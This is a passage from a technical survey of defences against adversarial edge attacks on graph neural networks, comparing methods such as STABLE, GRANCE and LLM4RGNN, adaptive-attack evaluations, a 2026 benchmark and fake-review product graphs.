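SG-GSR and DA-GNN both learn from observed edges, after filtering them or softening their targets. Other defences instead judge edge quality from node features, vectors learned without edge labels, how well a node fits its neighbourhood, or a language model's analysis of the nodes' text. Under Metattack, these defences do far better than a plain GCN. But all except a fixed test of feature similarity still pass messages along attacked edges or use some of them as positive examples. Giving up the usual link prediction loss therefore reduces the influence of attacked edges but doesn't eliminate it.

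### Raw features

Jaccard pruning deletes an edge if the Jaccard similarity of its two nodes' features is below a threshold. The test has no trained parameters, so false edges cannot corrupt it. On citation graphs the threshold is usually between 0.01 and 0.05. Two papers with 20 words each have a similarity of 0.026 if they share one word and 0.053 if they share two, so a threshold of 0.03 deletes an edge between them unless they share at least two words.

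In *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) counted the edges that such a test deletes from Cora under Metattack at a 20% perturbation rate. Of the 1,705 deleted edges, 691 (about 40%) were adversarial, whereas adversarial edges made up only 14% of all edges in Jin and colleagues' version of the attack. The other 1,014 deleted edges were original, though 259 of them joined papers from different classes. The test is informative, but it makes many mistakes, and these matter most when there are few adversarial edges to remove. On the clean graph, pruning lowered GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 81.8%.

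### Contrastive vectors

Li and colleagues' own defence, STABLE, uses this pruning only as a first step. It makes two altered copies, or views, of the pruned graph by restoring a random 20% of the deleted edges to each. A one-layer GCN, called the encoder, then learns node vectors by contrastive training, which teaches it to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log D(h_i, s_j) + \log\big(1-D(\tilde h_i, s_j)\big)\Big]$$

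$N$ is the number of nodes and $M$ the number of views. $h_i$ is node $i$'s vector on the pruned graph, and $\tilde h_i$ is the vector it gets after STABLE shuffles the features among the nodes. $s_j$ is the summary of view $j$, computed by averaging its node vectors and applying a sigmoid. $D$ is a learned function that estimates the probability that a vector and a summary belong together. The restored edges are meant to act as a mild attack that the encoder learns to ignore. By Li and colleagues' figures, each view gets back about 140 adversarial edges and 200 original ones, although they argue that most of the deleted edges can count as adversarial.

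After training, STABLE returns to the full attacked graph and deletes every edge between nodes whose vectors have a cosine similarity below a second threshold (0.2 on Cora). It also connects each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar vectors. The best $k$ on Cora rose from 1 on the clean graph to 7 at a 20% attack rate and 13 at 50%.

No term in this loss labels an edge as correct, so adversarial edges cannot become false positive training edges. The vectors also separate adversarial edges from genuine ones better than raw features do. When Li and colleagues tuned the thresholds so that each method deleted about 1,000 edges from attacked Cora, 58% of STABLE's deletions were adversarial, compared with 44% for Jaccard pruning.

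| Graph | GCN, clean | STABLE, clean | GCN, attacked | Jaccard pruning, attacked | STABLE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6% | 85.6% | 60.3% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.6% | 75.8% | 56.3% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Pubmed | 86.8% | 87.7% | 77.1% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| Polblogs | 95.0% | 96.0% | 68.5% | – | 88.5% |

*Node classification accuracy under Metattack at a 20% rate, averaged over ten runs, from Li and colleagues.*

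Part of the gain comes from the classifier. GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges, but Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the edges Metattack adds on Cora join nodes whose degrees sum to less than five. STABLE instead gives more weight to neighbours with many edges, in proportion to $(d_i d_j)^\alpha$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' degrees. If a node has a genuine neighbour with ten edges and a false one with two, GCN gives the false neighbour about twice the weight of the genuine one, while STABLE with $\alpha = 0.6$ gives it about 0.4 times the genuine one's weight.

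On Cora at the 20% rate, this change alone raised GCN from 60.3% to 69.6%, more than half of STABLE's total gain. It raised Jaccard pruning by only 0.3 points, to 73.4%. STABLE reached 77.8%, and the remaining 4.4 points must come from the learned vectors and the edges it adds.

The encoder still passes messages along any adversarial edges that survive the first pruning. Li and colleagues tested a version without that pruning, and it did worst of all their variants on Cora and Citeseer, below even one that trained on the pruned graph without altered views. The loss contains no edge labels, so the likely cause is messages passed along adversarial edges. Polblogs is a partial exception, because STABLE still beat GCN by 20 points there without pruning. The dataset has no features to prune by, so the encoder trained on the attacked graph with random edge changes as views.

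### Why false edges can pass a similarity test

In *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a contrastive encoder on an attacked graph without pruning. They used Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), the method that STABLE's loss adapts, on a version of Cora attacked with PGD, which chooses edge changes by gradient descent. They then plotted the similarity of the two endpoints' vectors for every original and perturbed edge. The distributions for the two kinds of edge looked much alike, so no similarity threshold would have separated them well.

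They attribute this to message passing, which makes the endpoints of a perturbed edge more similar. A link prediction loss would also draw the endpoints together, but this effect occurs without one. Suppose that each paper has one feature for the vocabulary of neural networks and one for genetics. Paper A and its two genuine neighbours have the features (1, 0), while paper D and its two have (0, 1). After one round of plain averaging, A and D have a cosine similarity of 0. If an attacker adds the edge A–D, the averages become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and the similarity rises to 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would keep the edge. With nine genuine neighbours each, A and D would reach a similarity of only about 0.2, so the added edges are hardest to detect between the low-degree nodes that Metattack tends to target.

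In this example the genuine edge A–B still has a higher similarity, 0.95, so ranking edges by similarity could work where a fixed threshold fails. The histogram does not fully support the explanation, because it shows that the two groups of edges overlap after the attack but does not compare the same pairs of nodes before and after. Feng and colleagues also measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which suits binary features better than DGI's real-valued vectors, and this choice could affect the amount of overlap. STABLE's higher deletion accuracy does not contradict their finding, because its encoder was trained on a graph that had already lost many of its false edges.

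### Nodes that do not fit their neighbourhood

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues score edges with CoLA, an existing anomaly detector. CoLA uses random walks to sample a small sub-graph around each node. A GCN turns the sub-graph into one vector, and a separate network computes a vector for the node from its own features. CoLA learns to give high scores to a node paired with its own sub-graph and low scores to a node paired with another node's sub-graph. A node's anomaly score is its score with another node's sub-graph minus its score with its own. For example, a node that scores 0.9 with its own sub-graph and 0.2 with another node's has an anomaly score of −0.7. If false neighbours reduce the 0.9 to 0.5, the anomaly score rises to −0.3.

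An edge's anomaly score is the sum of its endpoints' scores, and the method deletes the edges with the highest totals. The sum is useful because a false edge tends to make both of its endpoints look anomalous. But a genuine edge between two attacked papers also gets a high total, because the score depends only on the endpoints.

The second stage tries to recover genuine edges that the first deleted. It trains DGI on the remaining graph $G$, adds back a random batch of deleted edges to form $G'$, and computes what Feng and colleagues call the graph pollution degree:

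$$\text{GPD} = I\big(G, f_\theta(G)\big) - I\big(G', f_\theta(G')\big)$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much information the encoder's vectors $f_\theta$ contain about the graph. The method keeps the batch if the difference is below 0.0005, which means the encoder represents $G'$ nearly as well as $G$. A larger difference means the batch probably contains false edges. (One sentence in the paper says that a low value signals more pollution, but in the algorithm a high value is the warning.) The test applies to the whole batch, so a few false edges can get in with many genuine ones.

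| Graph | DGI | CoLA | STABLE | STRG | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.3% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 67.0% |
| Citeseer | 54.2% | 58.8% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Pubmed | 42.8% | 43.3% | 41.1% | 50.1% | 54.7% |
| Polblogs | 80.3% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% | 84.1% |

*Accuracy under PGD at a 20% rate, from Feng and colleagues. STRG is a 2023 defence that trains a GCN with the help of predicted labels.*

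The full method beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second stage, since deleting edges by anomaly score alone (the CoLA column) accounts for a third of the gain over DGI on Cora and almost none of it on Pubmed. The margins over older defences are less certain. Feng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 for Jaccard pruning and STABLE. If they applied these to raw word lists, even a threshold of 0.2 would delete an edge between two 20-word papers that share six words, so the baselines may have lost many genuine edges.

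Message passing does affect this kind of anomaly detection, although Feng and colleagues say it does not. The node's own vector is computed without it, but the vector for its sub-graph comes from a GCN. The random walks also follow attacked edges. When a walk from A crosses to D, CoLA trains on A and a sub-graph containing D as a matching pair. A false edge therefore contaminates the positive examples here too, although genuine neighbours in the same sub-graph dilute its effect. The method also assumes high homophily, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

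### Neighbours as weighted positive pairs

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Refine then Classify*, object to another part of STABLE, its use of a single summary for the whole graph. They found that on Cora the summary hardly changed as the attack rate rose, so it gives the encoder little information about the attack. They also found that, after training on Cora with a 25% attack, 73.1% of nodes' nearest neighbours differed from those in the original features. They interpret this as damage to the features, but an encoder that adds useful information from the graph should also change some neighbours.

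Their method, GRANCE, compares nodes with their neighbours instead. It adds edges between nodes with similar features and then creates two views. One loses all edges between dissimilar nodes, and the other loses only a random part of them. For node $i$, with vector $u_i$ in the cleaner view and $v_i$ in the other, the positive part of the loss is

$$\text{pos}_i = e^{\kappa(u_i,v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j\in N_i^{t}} r_{ij}\,e^{\kappa(u_i,u_j)/\tau} + \sum_{j\in N_i^{s}} r_{ij}\,e^{\kappa(u_i,u_j)/\tau}$$

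Here $\kappa$ is a similarity measure and $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant. $N_i^t$ contains the node's neighbours in the graph, and $N_i^s$ those with similar features. Training maximises $\log\,[\text{pos}_i/(\text{pos}_i+\text{neg}_i)]$, where $\text{neg}_i$ sums the same exponential over other nodes. The reliability $r_{ij}$ reduces the weight of a suspicious neighbour in the loss. It comes from an estimator that softly assigns nodes to clusters using their vectors.

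The set $N_i^t$ includes every observed edge that survived the cut, so GRANCE still trains on observed edges as positives. Its loss is a form of link prediction loss with protection against false positives. Some of that protection comes from the gradient, in which each edge pulls its endpoints together with a force proportional to $r_{ij}\,e^{\kappa(u_i,u_j)/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5 and equal reliabilities, a genuine edge with a similarity of 0.9 pulls five times as hard as a false edge with a similarity of 0.1. Under the cross-entropy loss, the false edge would pull harder because it is poorly fitted. But if message passing has already raised the false edge's similarity to 0.6, the genuine edge pulls only 1.8 times as hard. The reliability estimator has the same weakness, since it uses vectors that message passing has mixed.

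| Graph | GCN | STABLE | GRANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.3% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Citeseer | 56.3% | 71.2% | 74.4% |
| Cora-ML | 49.4% | 70.2% | 79.7% |
| BlogCatalog | 36.5% | 67.4% | 88.4% |

*Accuracy under Metattack at a 25% rate, from Zhuang and colleagues. BlogCatalog is a social network of bloggers.*

Zhuang and colleagues removed the parts of GRANCE one at a time on Cora and Citeseer. Accuracy fell most without the feature-based preparation of the graph. Removing the reliability estimates caused a smaller but noticeable drop. Features may also explain much of GRANCE's large lead on BlogCatalog, where SimPGCN, an older defence that combines the graph with edges between similar nodes, reached 84.5%. GRANCE's classifier also differs from STABLE's. It learns neighbour weights between −1 and 1, so it can subtract a suspicious neighbour's message.

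### A language model's judgement

When nodes have text, a language model can predict from the text alone whether two of them should be linked. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a defence called LLM4RGNN. Asking OpenAI's GPT-4 about every possible pair of papers in the Pubmed dataset would have cost about $9.7 million, so LLM4RGNN uses a smaller local model trained with GPT-4's help.

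To make training data, they attacked a clean citation graph of recent papers with Metattack, Nettack and a third method. GPT-4 then read the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers and gave each pair a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 to 6. Since they knew which edges the attacks had added, they kept only the answers that scored those edges 1 to 3 and genuine edges 4 to 6. This left 26,518 examples, which cost $247. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model, on these examples took under nine hours. A smaller set of 5,000 examples, which cost $47, was enough to beat earlier defences.

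On a new attacked graph, the fine-tuned language model scores each observed edge, and LLM4RGNN deletes those with low scores. To find missing edges, it then trains a separate predictor, a small neural network that takes the text vectors of two nodes. The positive examples are observed edges that the language model scored 5 or 6, and the negative examples are those it scored 4 or below. If there are too few negatives, LLM4RGNN adds pairs of nodes with dissimilar text.

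An edge therefore no longer counts as a positive example just because it is in the graph. If the language model recognises A–D as false, A–D becomes a negative example and trains the predictor to score similar pairs lower, whereas the ordinary link prediction loss would train it to score them higher. A false edge can become a positive only if the language model misses it. On Cora at a 20% rate, the language model missed 102 of 1,053 adversarial edges (GPT-4 itself missed 90), so at most those 102 could be among the predictor's positives.

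| Graph | Adversarial edges deleted | Original edges | Edges added | STABLE | LLM4RGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 5,429 | 9,878 | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Citeseer | 89.1% | 4,225 | 7,215 | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Pubmed | 56.9% | 44,338 | 97,057 | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| OGBN-Arxiv (sample) | 96.3% | 33,520 | 52,621 | 58.2% | 69.2% |
| OGBN-Products (sample) | 69.5% | 29,676 | 46,827 | 72.2% | 76.6% |

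*Results under Metattack at a 20% rate, from Zhang and colleagues. The last two columns give accuracy, with a GCN as LLM4RGNN's classifier. OGBN-Arxiv is a citation graph and OGBN-Products a graph of products.*

On Cora, deleting edges alone gave 78.7% accuracy, the same as STABLE, and adding edges contributed another 2.7 points. On Pubmed, the language model missed more than two fifths of the adversarial edges, yet accuracy was only about half a point below that of a GCN on the clean graph. The defence added more than twice as many edges as the graph originally had, which probably diluted the effect of the adversarial edges it missed. Li and colleagues reported 87.2% for STABLE on Pubmed at the same rate, so the attacked graphs probably differ between studies, and comparisons between them need care.

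Zhang and colleagues report how many adversarial edges the model deleted, but not how many genuine ones, so its precision is unknown. They also trained it on edges from Metattack and Nettack, two of the attacks in the tests. It did about as well on edges from DICE, which was not in the training data, deleting 86% to 89% of the false edges DICE added to Cora. Cora's papers are old and public, so the language models' pre-training data may include them, and perhaps papers citing them.

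Scoring one edge took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, and each main experiment finished within 90 minutes. The need for text is a larger obstacle than running time. The method cannot run on a graph like Polblogs, where the nodes have no text, though replacing 10% to 40% of the text at random changed accuracy by less than two points on Cora and Citeseer.

### Where attacked edges come back in

| Method | What it assumes is reliable | How attacked edges still affect training | Where it is weak |
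|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard pruning | Node features | Only through the final classifier | Related papers with different vocabularies; graphs without features |
| STABLE | Features, for the first pruning | Messages in the encoder | Low-degree nodes whose false neighbours survive the pruning |
| CoLA with GPD | Most of each node's neighbourhood | Messages, and sub-graphs used as positives | Low homophily; heavily attacked nodes |
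| GRANCE | Node features | Messages, and surviving edges used as positives | Misleading features |
| LLM4RGNN | Text and the language model's judgement | Misjudged edges used as positives | Graphs without text; false edges between related texts |

*The weaknesses are partly inferred from how each method works.*

Removing edge labels does not by itself protect a model. DGI has no link prediction loss, but in Feng and colleagues' tests its accuracy on Cora fell from 72.3% at a 5% rate to 49.9% at 40%. Keeping the link prediction loss is not necessarily a handicap. SG-GSR trains one on the edges its extraction step keeps, and it beat STABLE on Cora in both studies that compared them. The gains from these defences seem to depend more on how well they clean the graph and which edges they add than on whether their loss uses edge labels.

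LLM4RGNN's edge predictor uses only text vectors and receives no messages from neighbours, so it could be used to measure the effect of false labels separately. An experimenter could train it once with all observed edges as positives and once with the language model's labels, keeping the negatives the same, and compare how each version scores the known adversarial edges. Any difference would come from the positive labels. Zhang and colleagues' ablation only switches the predictor on or off, so it does not measure this effect.

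## Attacks that take the defence into account

The accuracy figures for RS-GNN, SG-GSR and STABLE come mostly from attacks planned against a plain or simplified GCN. An adaptive attacker, who knows how a defence scores edges, can instead choose edges that will score well. In the first broad test of adaptive attacks, seven well-known defences lost about 40% of their measured robustness on average, and almost half of them did worse than an undefended GCN. No published adaptive attack on RS-GNN or SG-GSR seems to exist, so nobody knows how much of their advantage would remain under one.

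### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

Let $f$ be a defended model, $\Phi(G)$ the set of attacked graphs within the attacker's budget, and $\hat G_{\text{fixed}}$ the graph that a fixed attack such as Metattack produces. Then

$$\min_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)} \text{acc}(f,\hat G)\;\le\;\text{acc}(f,\hat G_{\text{fixed}})$$

A defence's accuracy against the worst possible attack can be lower than its accuracy against Metattack. A test with Metattack measures accuracy on only one of the graphs an attacker could produce. Metattack selects that graph because it harms a simplified GCN, and the defence may handle it unusually well.

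Suppose paper A, on neural networks, has four genuine neighbours, and the attacker can add one edge. Paper D is about genetics and has no words in common with A. Paper E is also about genetics but shares some words with A, so at the same edge weight it moves A's vector half as far as D does. A plain average gives each of the five neighbours a weight of 20%, so adding D does twice as much harm as adding E.

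Suppose a link predictor scores A's genuine neighbours at 3, E at 2 and D at 0. If we ignore the self-loop and the activation function, the softmax gives D a weight of 1.2% and E a weight of 8.4%, so E does about 3.4 times as much harm as D. An attacker who planned against a GCN would choose D, and the defence would seem to remove 94% of the harm. Against an attacker who chose E, it would remove 79%, so the defence still helps, but less than a test against the fixed attack suggests.

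Unlike a fixed rule, a trained link predictor can also be attacked through its training data, which includes the attacker's edges. In the two-class example, reversing the scores took a perturbation rate of 60%, but only 6% when the false edges were concentrated on one recognisable group of node pairs. Metattack does not search for such groups because its simplified GCN has no link prediction loss.

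### The first broad adaptive test

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022) sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments.

| Defence | How it protects the model |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features (Jaccard pruning) |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simpler, low-rank approximation |
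| ProGNN | Learns a new weight for every pair of nodes |
| GNNGuard | Weights edges by the similarity of their nodes' vectors at each layer |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and discounts uncertain values |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours that are far from the median neighbour |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly reduced features and rewards consistent predictions |

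None of the seven trains a link predictor. ProGNN and GNNGuard come closest to learned edge weighting, and Jaccard-GCN uses the same kind of feature filter as SG-GSR on Cora. ProGNN also treats observed edges as targets. Its loss includes the terms

$$\beta_1\sum_{i,j}(S_{ij}-A_{ij})^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,d_{ij}^2$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the learned weight, $A_{ij}$ is 1 for an observed edge and 0 otherwise, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two nodes' features after scaling for degree. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term pulls every observed edge towards a weight of 1, including the false ones. If we hold the degrees fixed and leave out ProGNN's other terms, the best weight for an observed edge is

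$$S_{ij}^*=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\beta_2\,d_{ij}^2}{4\beta_1}\Big)$$

If a defence weights edges by the feature distance between their nodes, a false edge loses weight only when its nodes have different features. An attacker can give a false edge the same weight as a genuine one by matching its feature distance.

The researchers tested each defence on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five data splits and 10% of the nodes labelled. They attacked whole graphs by changing up to 15% of the edges, and single nodes by changing up to twice as many edges as the node had. They ran both kinds of attack before and after training. The attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. For comparison, the researchers also planned attacks against a GCN and tested each defence on the resulting graphs.

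They summarised the attacks on whole graphs with one number. It is the area between the defence's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron that ignores the edges, up to the budget $b_0$ at which the two meet:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the defence's accuracy at budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the perceptron's accuracy. Beyond $b_0$, the defender would do better to discard the graph. Suppose the perceptron's accuracy is 60%, and the defence's accuracy falls linearly from 84% to 60% as the budget grows to 12%. If an adaptive attack lowers the defence's accuracy to 60% at a budget of 7.2%, the area shrinks by 40%, which is a 40% loss of robustness but not a 40-point drop in accuracy.

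Adaptive attacks lowered this measure, or the corresponding one for single nodes, by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Most of the defences that did not fall below GCN performed about as well as it did. GRAND and the median-based defence kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers claimed. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora-ML at a budget of only 2%.

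The researchers retuned most of the defences to resist the adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph, and tuned GCN in the same way, so the test was not biased against the defences. Every attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. The researchers argue that this limit is probably tighter for GCN, because many people have worked on attacking it. Better attacks could therefore lower the defences' scores further.

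### Edges that preserve similarity

The adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN used only edges that the filter would not delete. These edges joined nodes of different classes about as often as the edges chosen against GCN did, so the filter hardly limited the attacker's choice of classes. The researchers had a working attack after about half an hour.

GNNGuard restricted the attacker more, because added edges had to join similar nodes to pass its rule. More of the changed pairs shared a class than in attacks on GCN. The attacker also deleted more edges, which a link predictor used only for reweighting can't restore. RS-GNN and SG-GSR could replace some of them, since both add new edges.

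The results also held on OGB-Arxiv, a much larger citation graph with about 170,000 papers. The researchers built a version of the feature filter for this test that handles continuous features. The filter offered some protection against an attack planned on GCN, but did slightly worse than GCN under an adaptive attack. They ran this experiment with a single random seed.

### Tuning, targets and rankings in the 2026 benchmark

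*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) examines how experimental choices affect these comparisons. It reports 453,461 training runs with six published attacks, a simple baseline attack and nine defences. The defences include GNNGuard, GRAND and Jaccard pruning, but not SuperGAT, RS-GNN, SG-GSR or STABLE. All the attacks target chosen nodes, so the benchmark does not cover Metattack either.

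The first choice is how to tune the model under attack. Many studies fix its settings in advance, whereas a practitioner would tune them on validation data. In tests on undefended models, tuning them changed the share of targets that an attack made the model misclassify by 5.2 percentage points on average. The changes ranged from a fall of 16.4 points to a rise of 19.1, so fixed settings can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

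The choice of targets has a larger average effect. The usual procedure, taken from the Nettack experiments, selects nodes by how confidently the model classifies them and adds some random ones. Ngo and colleagues also included the nodes with the most and the fewest edges, which lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average. On Cora, the three strongest attacks caused about 88% of nodes with one edge to be misclassified, but only 31% of nodes with ten.

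The earlier adaptive study did not find low-degree nodes especially vulnerable when the budget was proportional to each node's degree. The two findings are compatible because one changed edge makes up half the neighbourhood of a node with two edges but only a tenth for a node with ten. Whether low-degree nodes look especially vulnerable depends partly on how the experimenter defines the budget.

Rankings of attacks also varied between settings. On undefended models, Nettack had an average rank of 1.6 out of 7 on graphs with high homophily but 5.5 on graphs with low homophily. FGA, a fast gradient attack, was the strongest attack on the ElasticGNN defence but the second weakest on the GARNET defence. A study that used only FGA could therefore rank these two defences wrongly.

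The baseline attack uses no gradients and no model. It samples edges at random and picks among them by simple measures such as degree. It was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the three citation graphs, but the strongest in 18 of 45 poisoning settings against defended ones. The more elaborate attacks lost much of their advantage when the victim model did not resemble the GCN used to plan them.

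| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 29.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| RobustGCN (RGCN) | 30.2% | 27.2% | 31.2% |
| Jaccard pruning | 24.0% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| GRAND | 20.8% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 19.0% | – |
| GNNGuard | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

*Share of targets misclassified after one edge change before training, averaged over the seven attacks, from Ngo and colleagues. Lower is better for the defence. The GCN row is calculated from their results for each attack. RUNG reduces the influence of edges between very different nodes, and did not finish on Pubmed.*

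GNNGuard is clearly the best defence in this table, but most of these attacks did not take its similarity rule into account. The measure also favours GNNGuard because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model that ignores the graph can therefore score perfectly and still have low overall accuracy. On Chameleon, a low-homophily graph of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack changed any of its predictions.

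In the benchmark's one adaptive test, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD, a gradient attack designed for large graphs, directly on the defended models. The results differed only marginally from those of the version planned on a GCN. This may not contradict the earlier 40% loss, because a direct gradient attack may miss changes that a tailored one would find. When a defence deletes every edge below a threshold, a small change to a deleted edge has no effect, so the gradient for that edge is zero and can't guide the attack. The 2022 study worked around such steps when planning its attacks, then tested them on the intact defence. Ngo and colleagues left out fully tailored attacks because they wanted to study attackers who don't know the defence.

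### Attacks on link predictors

Other attacks aim at link prediction itself. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, attacked the graph autoencoder, which computes node vectors with a two-layer GCN and scores a pair by the dot product of its vectors, much as SuperGAT does. It trains on all pairs, and the loss for each observed edge is multiplied by

$$w=\frac{N^2-\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}$$

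where $N$ is the number of nodes. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, $w$ is about 494, so one false positive edge counts as much as 494 unconnected pairs.

Chen and colleagues' attack tries to make a graph autoencoder mispredict whether one chosen pair of nodes is linked. They train the autoencoder on the original graph, use gradients to find the edges whose addition or removal would most increase the error on that pair, and change a few at a time. They report that changing a few edges out of thousands was enough. Because the autoencoder was trained on the original graph, the attack works through noise in the input rather than false training labels.

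The altered graphs also worsened the predictions of six other link prediction methods, including node2vec. The autoencoder was the most robust of the seven, even though the attack was planned against it. The result is relevant to SG-GSR, which relies on node2vec on Polblogs, but the test measured whether node2vec could predict a chosen missing link, not whether it could separate false edges from genuine ones.

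*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* is closer to the problem of false positives, because the victim trains on the altered graph. The victim is a variational graph autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for each node's vector. It is trained to reconstruct the observed edges, so any edge the attacker adds is both a false positive and a false channel for messages. The attacker sees the whole graph, including features and labels, but doesn't know the victim's exact architecture or settings. The attacker trains a substitute model and adds up the attack's loss over all of that model's training rounds, whereas Metattack uses the loss at the end of training. In tests on three datasets, the attack reduced link prediction performance significantly, and by more than earlier attacks did.

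One stated aim of this attack is to make the model predict a link between two unrelated nodes. This would not affect SuperGAT, which only reweights observed edges, but RS-GNN could add a false edge between the nodes if they also had similar features. Neither attack paper tests edge weights or node classification, so they show that attackers can corrupt a link predictor's scores but don't measure how much this would harm a GNN that uses the scores as weights.

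### What an adaptive attack could do to RS-GNN and SG-GSR

The earlier results allow some estimates for the two methods that reweight or clean their positives. A kind of pair passes RS-GNN's threshold only if it is at least 5.6 times as common among the positives as among the sampled negatives. If the attacker only adds edges, a perturbation rate of 15% makes 13% of the positives false. These false edges would pass the threshold if they were concentrated on a kind that makes up less than 2.3% of random pairs. With seven classes of equal size, 2.3% of random pairs is a little over half of the pairs between two particular classes.

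This calculation assumes that the predictor can recognise the group from node features. It also leaves out the classification loss, which would count against some of these edges. RS-GNN's similarity factors are too weak at the published setting to protect much.

An attacker targeting SG-GSR would do best to add edges that pass its extraction step. Under Metattack, only about 4% of the edges SG-GSR keeps on Cora are false. If all 981 false edges had above-median feature similarity, they would make up 34% of the extracted sub-graph, double their 17% share of the full graph. The attacker could choose from more than two million cross-class pairs in Cora, though it is unclear how many are similar enough. Each such edge would do less harm than one of Metattack's, because its message would be closer to those of the genuine neighbours.

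As with the PR-BCD result, a real test would need care because an attack that simply followed gradients through SG-GSR or RS-GNN could fail and make the defence look stronger than it is. SG-GSR's extraction has a hard cut-off, and RS-GNN's edge weights have zero gradient wherever they are 0.

An easier first step would be to run both methods on the attacked graphs that *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* released in 2022. If a method lost its advantage over GCN on any of these graphs, that would be enough to show that it is not robust. Keeping the advantage on all of them would be weaker evidence of robustness, since the paper notes that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the graphs designed against it had been left out.

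### How much a real attacker would know

Defenders can reply that a real attacker rarely has full knowledge of the model and the data. The 2022 study accepts this and says that attacks planned on another model are also relevant to security. Ngo and colleagues designed their benchmark around attackers with limited knowledge. In their tests on the citation graphs, defences cut Nettack's average success under poisoning from 53.6% to 23.6%, so they do help when the attack is planned on a different model.

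Computing time also limits attackers. On OGB-Arxiv, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours, and one of those was the simple baseline. The 25% rate in the SG-GSR experiments meant 1,268 changes to Cora's citations, far more than most attackers could make unnoticed. The standard tests are therefore harsher than a realistic attack in the number of changes, although they assume less knowledge of the defence.

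But an attacker may not need to know the exact defence. In the 2022 study, a tailored attack was the most effective in 15 of 16 comparisons, yet graphs altered to defeat one defence often did serious damage to others, especially graphs altered to defeat ProGNN. An attacker who guesses that the victim uses some form of edge weighting could prepare against a public method of that type. The code for RS-GNN and SG-GSR is public, so an attacker could study either one. The computation required is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because PR-BCD was one of the attacks that finished on OGB-Arxiv, and the 2022 study used it for its adaptive attack on that graph.

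## Fraud and recommendation data: false positives outside citation graphs

On a shopping site, a false edge can appear when a fraudster reviews a product they have never used, or when a customer buys a book and dislikes it. In a simulation of review fraud, SG-GSR is the most accurate model but loses slightly more accuracy than plain SuperGAT, so the test does not show that it is better at discounting false edges. Recommendation data give clearer evidence that false positives harm a link predictor. False positives in these data also tend to have a high loss early in training, but so do some genuine interactions, and an attacker can add false edges that do not have a high loss.

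### Fake reviews in product graphs

In and colleagues built two graphs, Garden and Pet, from Amazon reviews. The nodes are products, and an edge joins two products that the same user reviewed. A product's features record the words in its reviews, and the model predicts which of five categories the product belongs to. Garden has 7,902 products and 19,383 edges, and Pet has 8,664 products and 69,603 edges.

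They then simulated 100 fraudsters, each of whom reviews 100 random products in Garden or 200 in Pet. Each fake review copies the text of a random genuine one, so it reads naturally but usually describes a different product. A fraudster therefore corrupts both the edges and the features. Random selection would give about 72% of the products in Garden and 90% in Pet at least one fake review.

It is less clear how many false edges this creates. The products that one fraudster reviews in Garden form 4,950 pairs, so 100 fraudsters could add up to 495,000 edges, 25 times as many as the graph has. The number would be far smaller if an edge required several shared reviewers. In and colleagues give a single edge count for each dataset and don't report what share is false. Their code for generating the data is public, so anyone could count the false edges.

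| Model | Garden, clean | Garden, fraud | Points lost | Pet, clean | Pet, fraud | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGAT | 86.0% | 81.8% | 4.2 | 87.3% | 80.6% | 6.7 |
| SG-GSR | 88.3% | 83.3% | 5.0 | 89.4% | 81.9% | 7.5 |
| ElasticGNN | 88.4% | 82.9% | 5.5 | 88.9% | 81.3% | 7.6 |
| STABLE | 84.3% | 81.0% | 3.3 | 87.9% | 80.8% | 7.1 |
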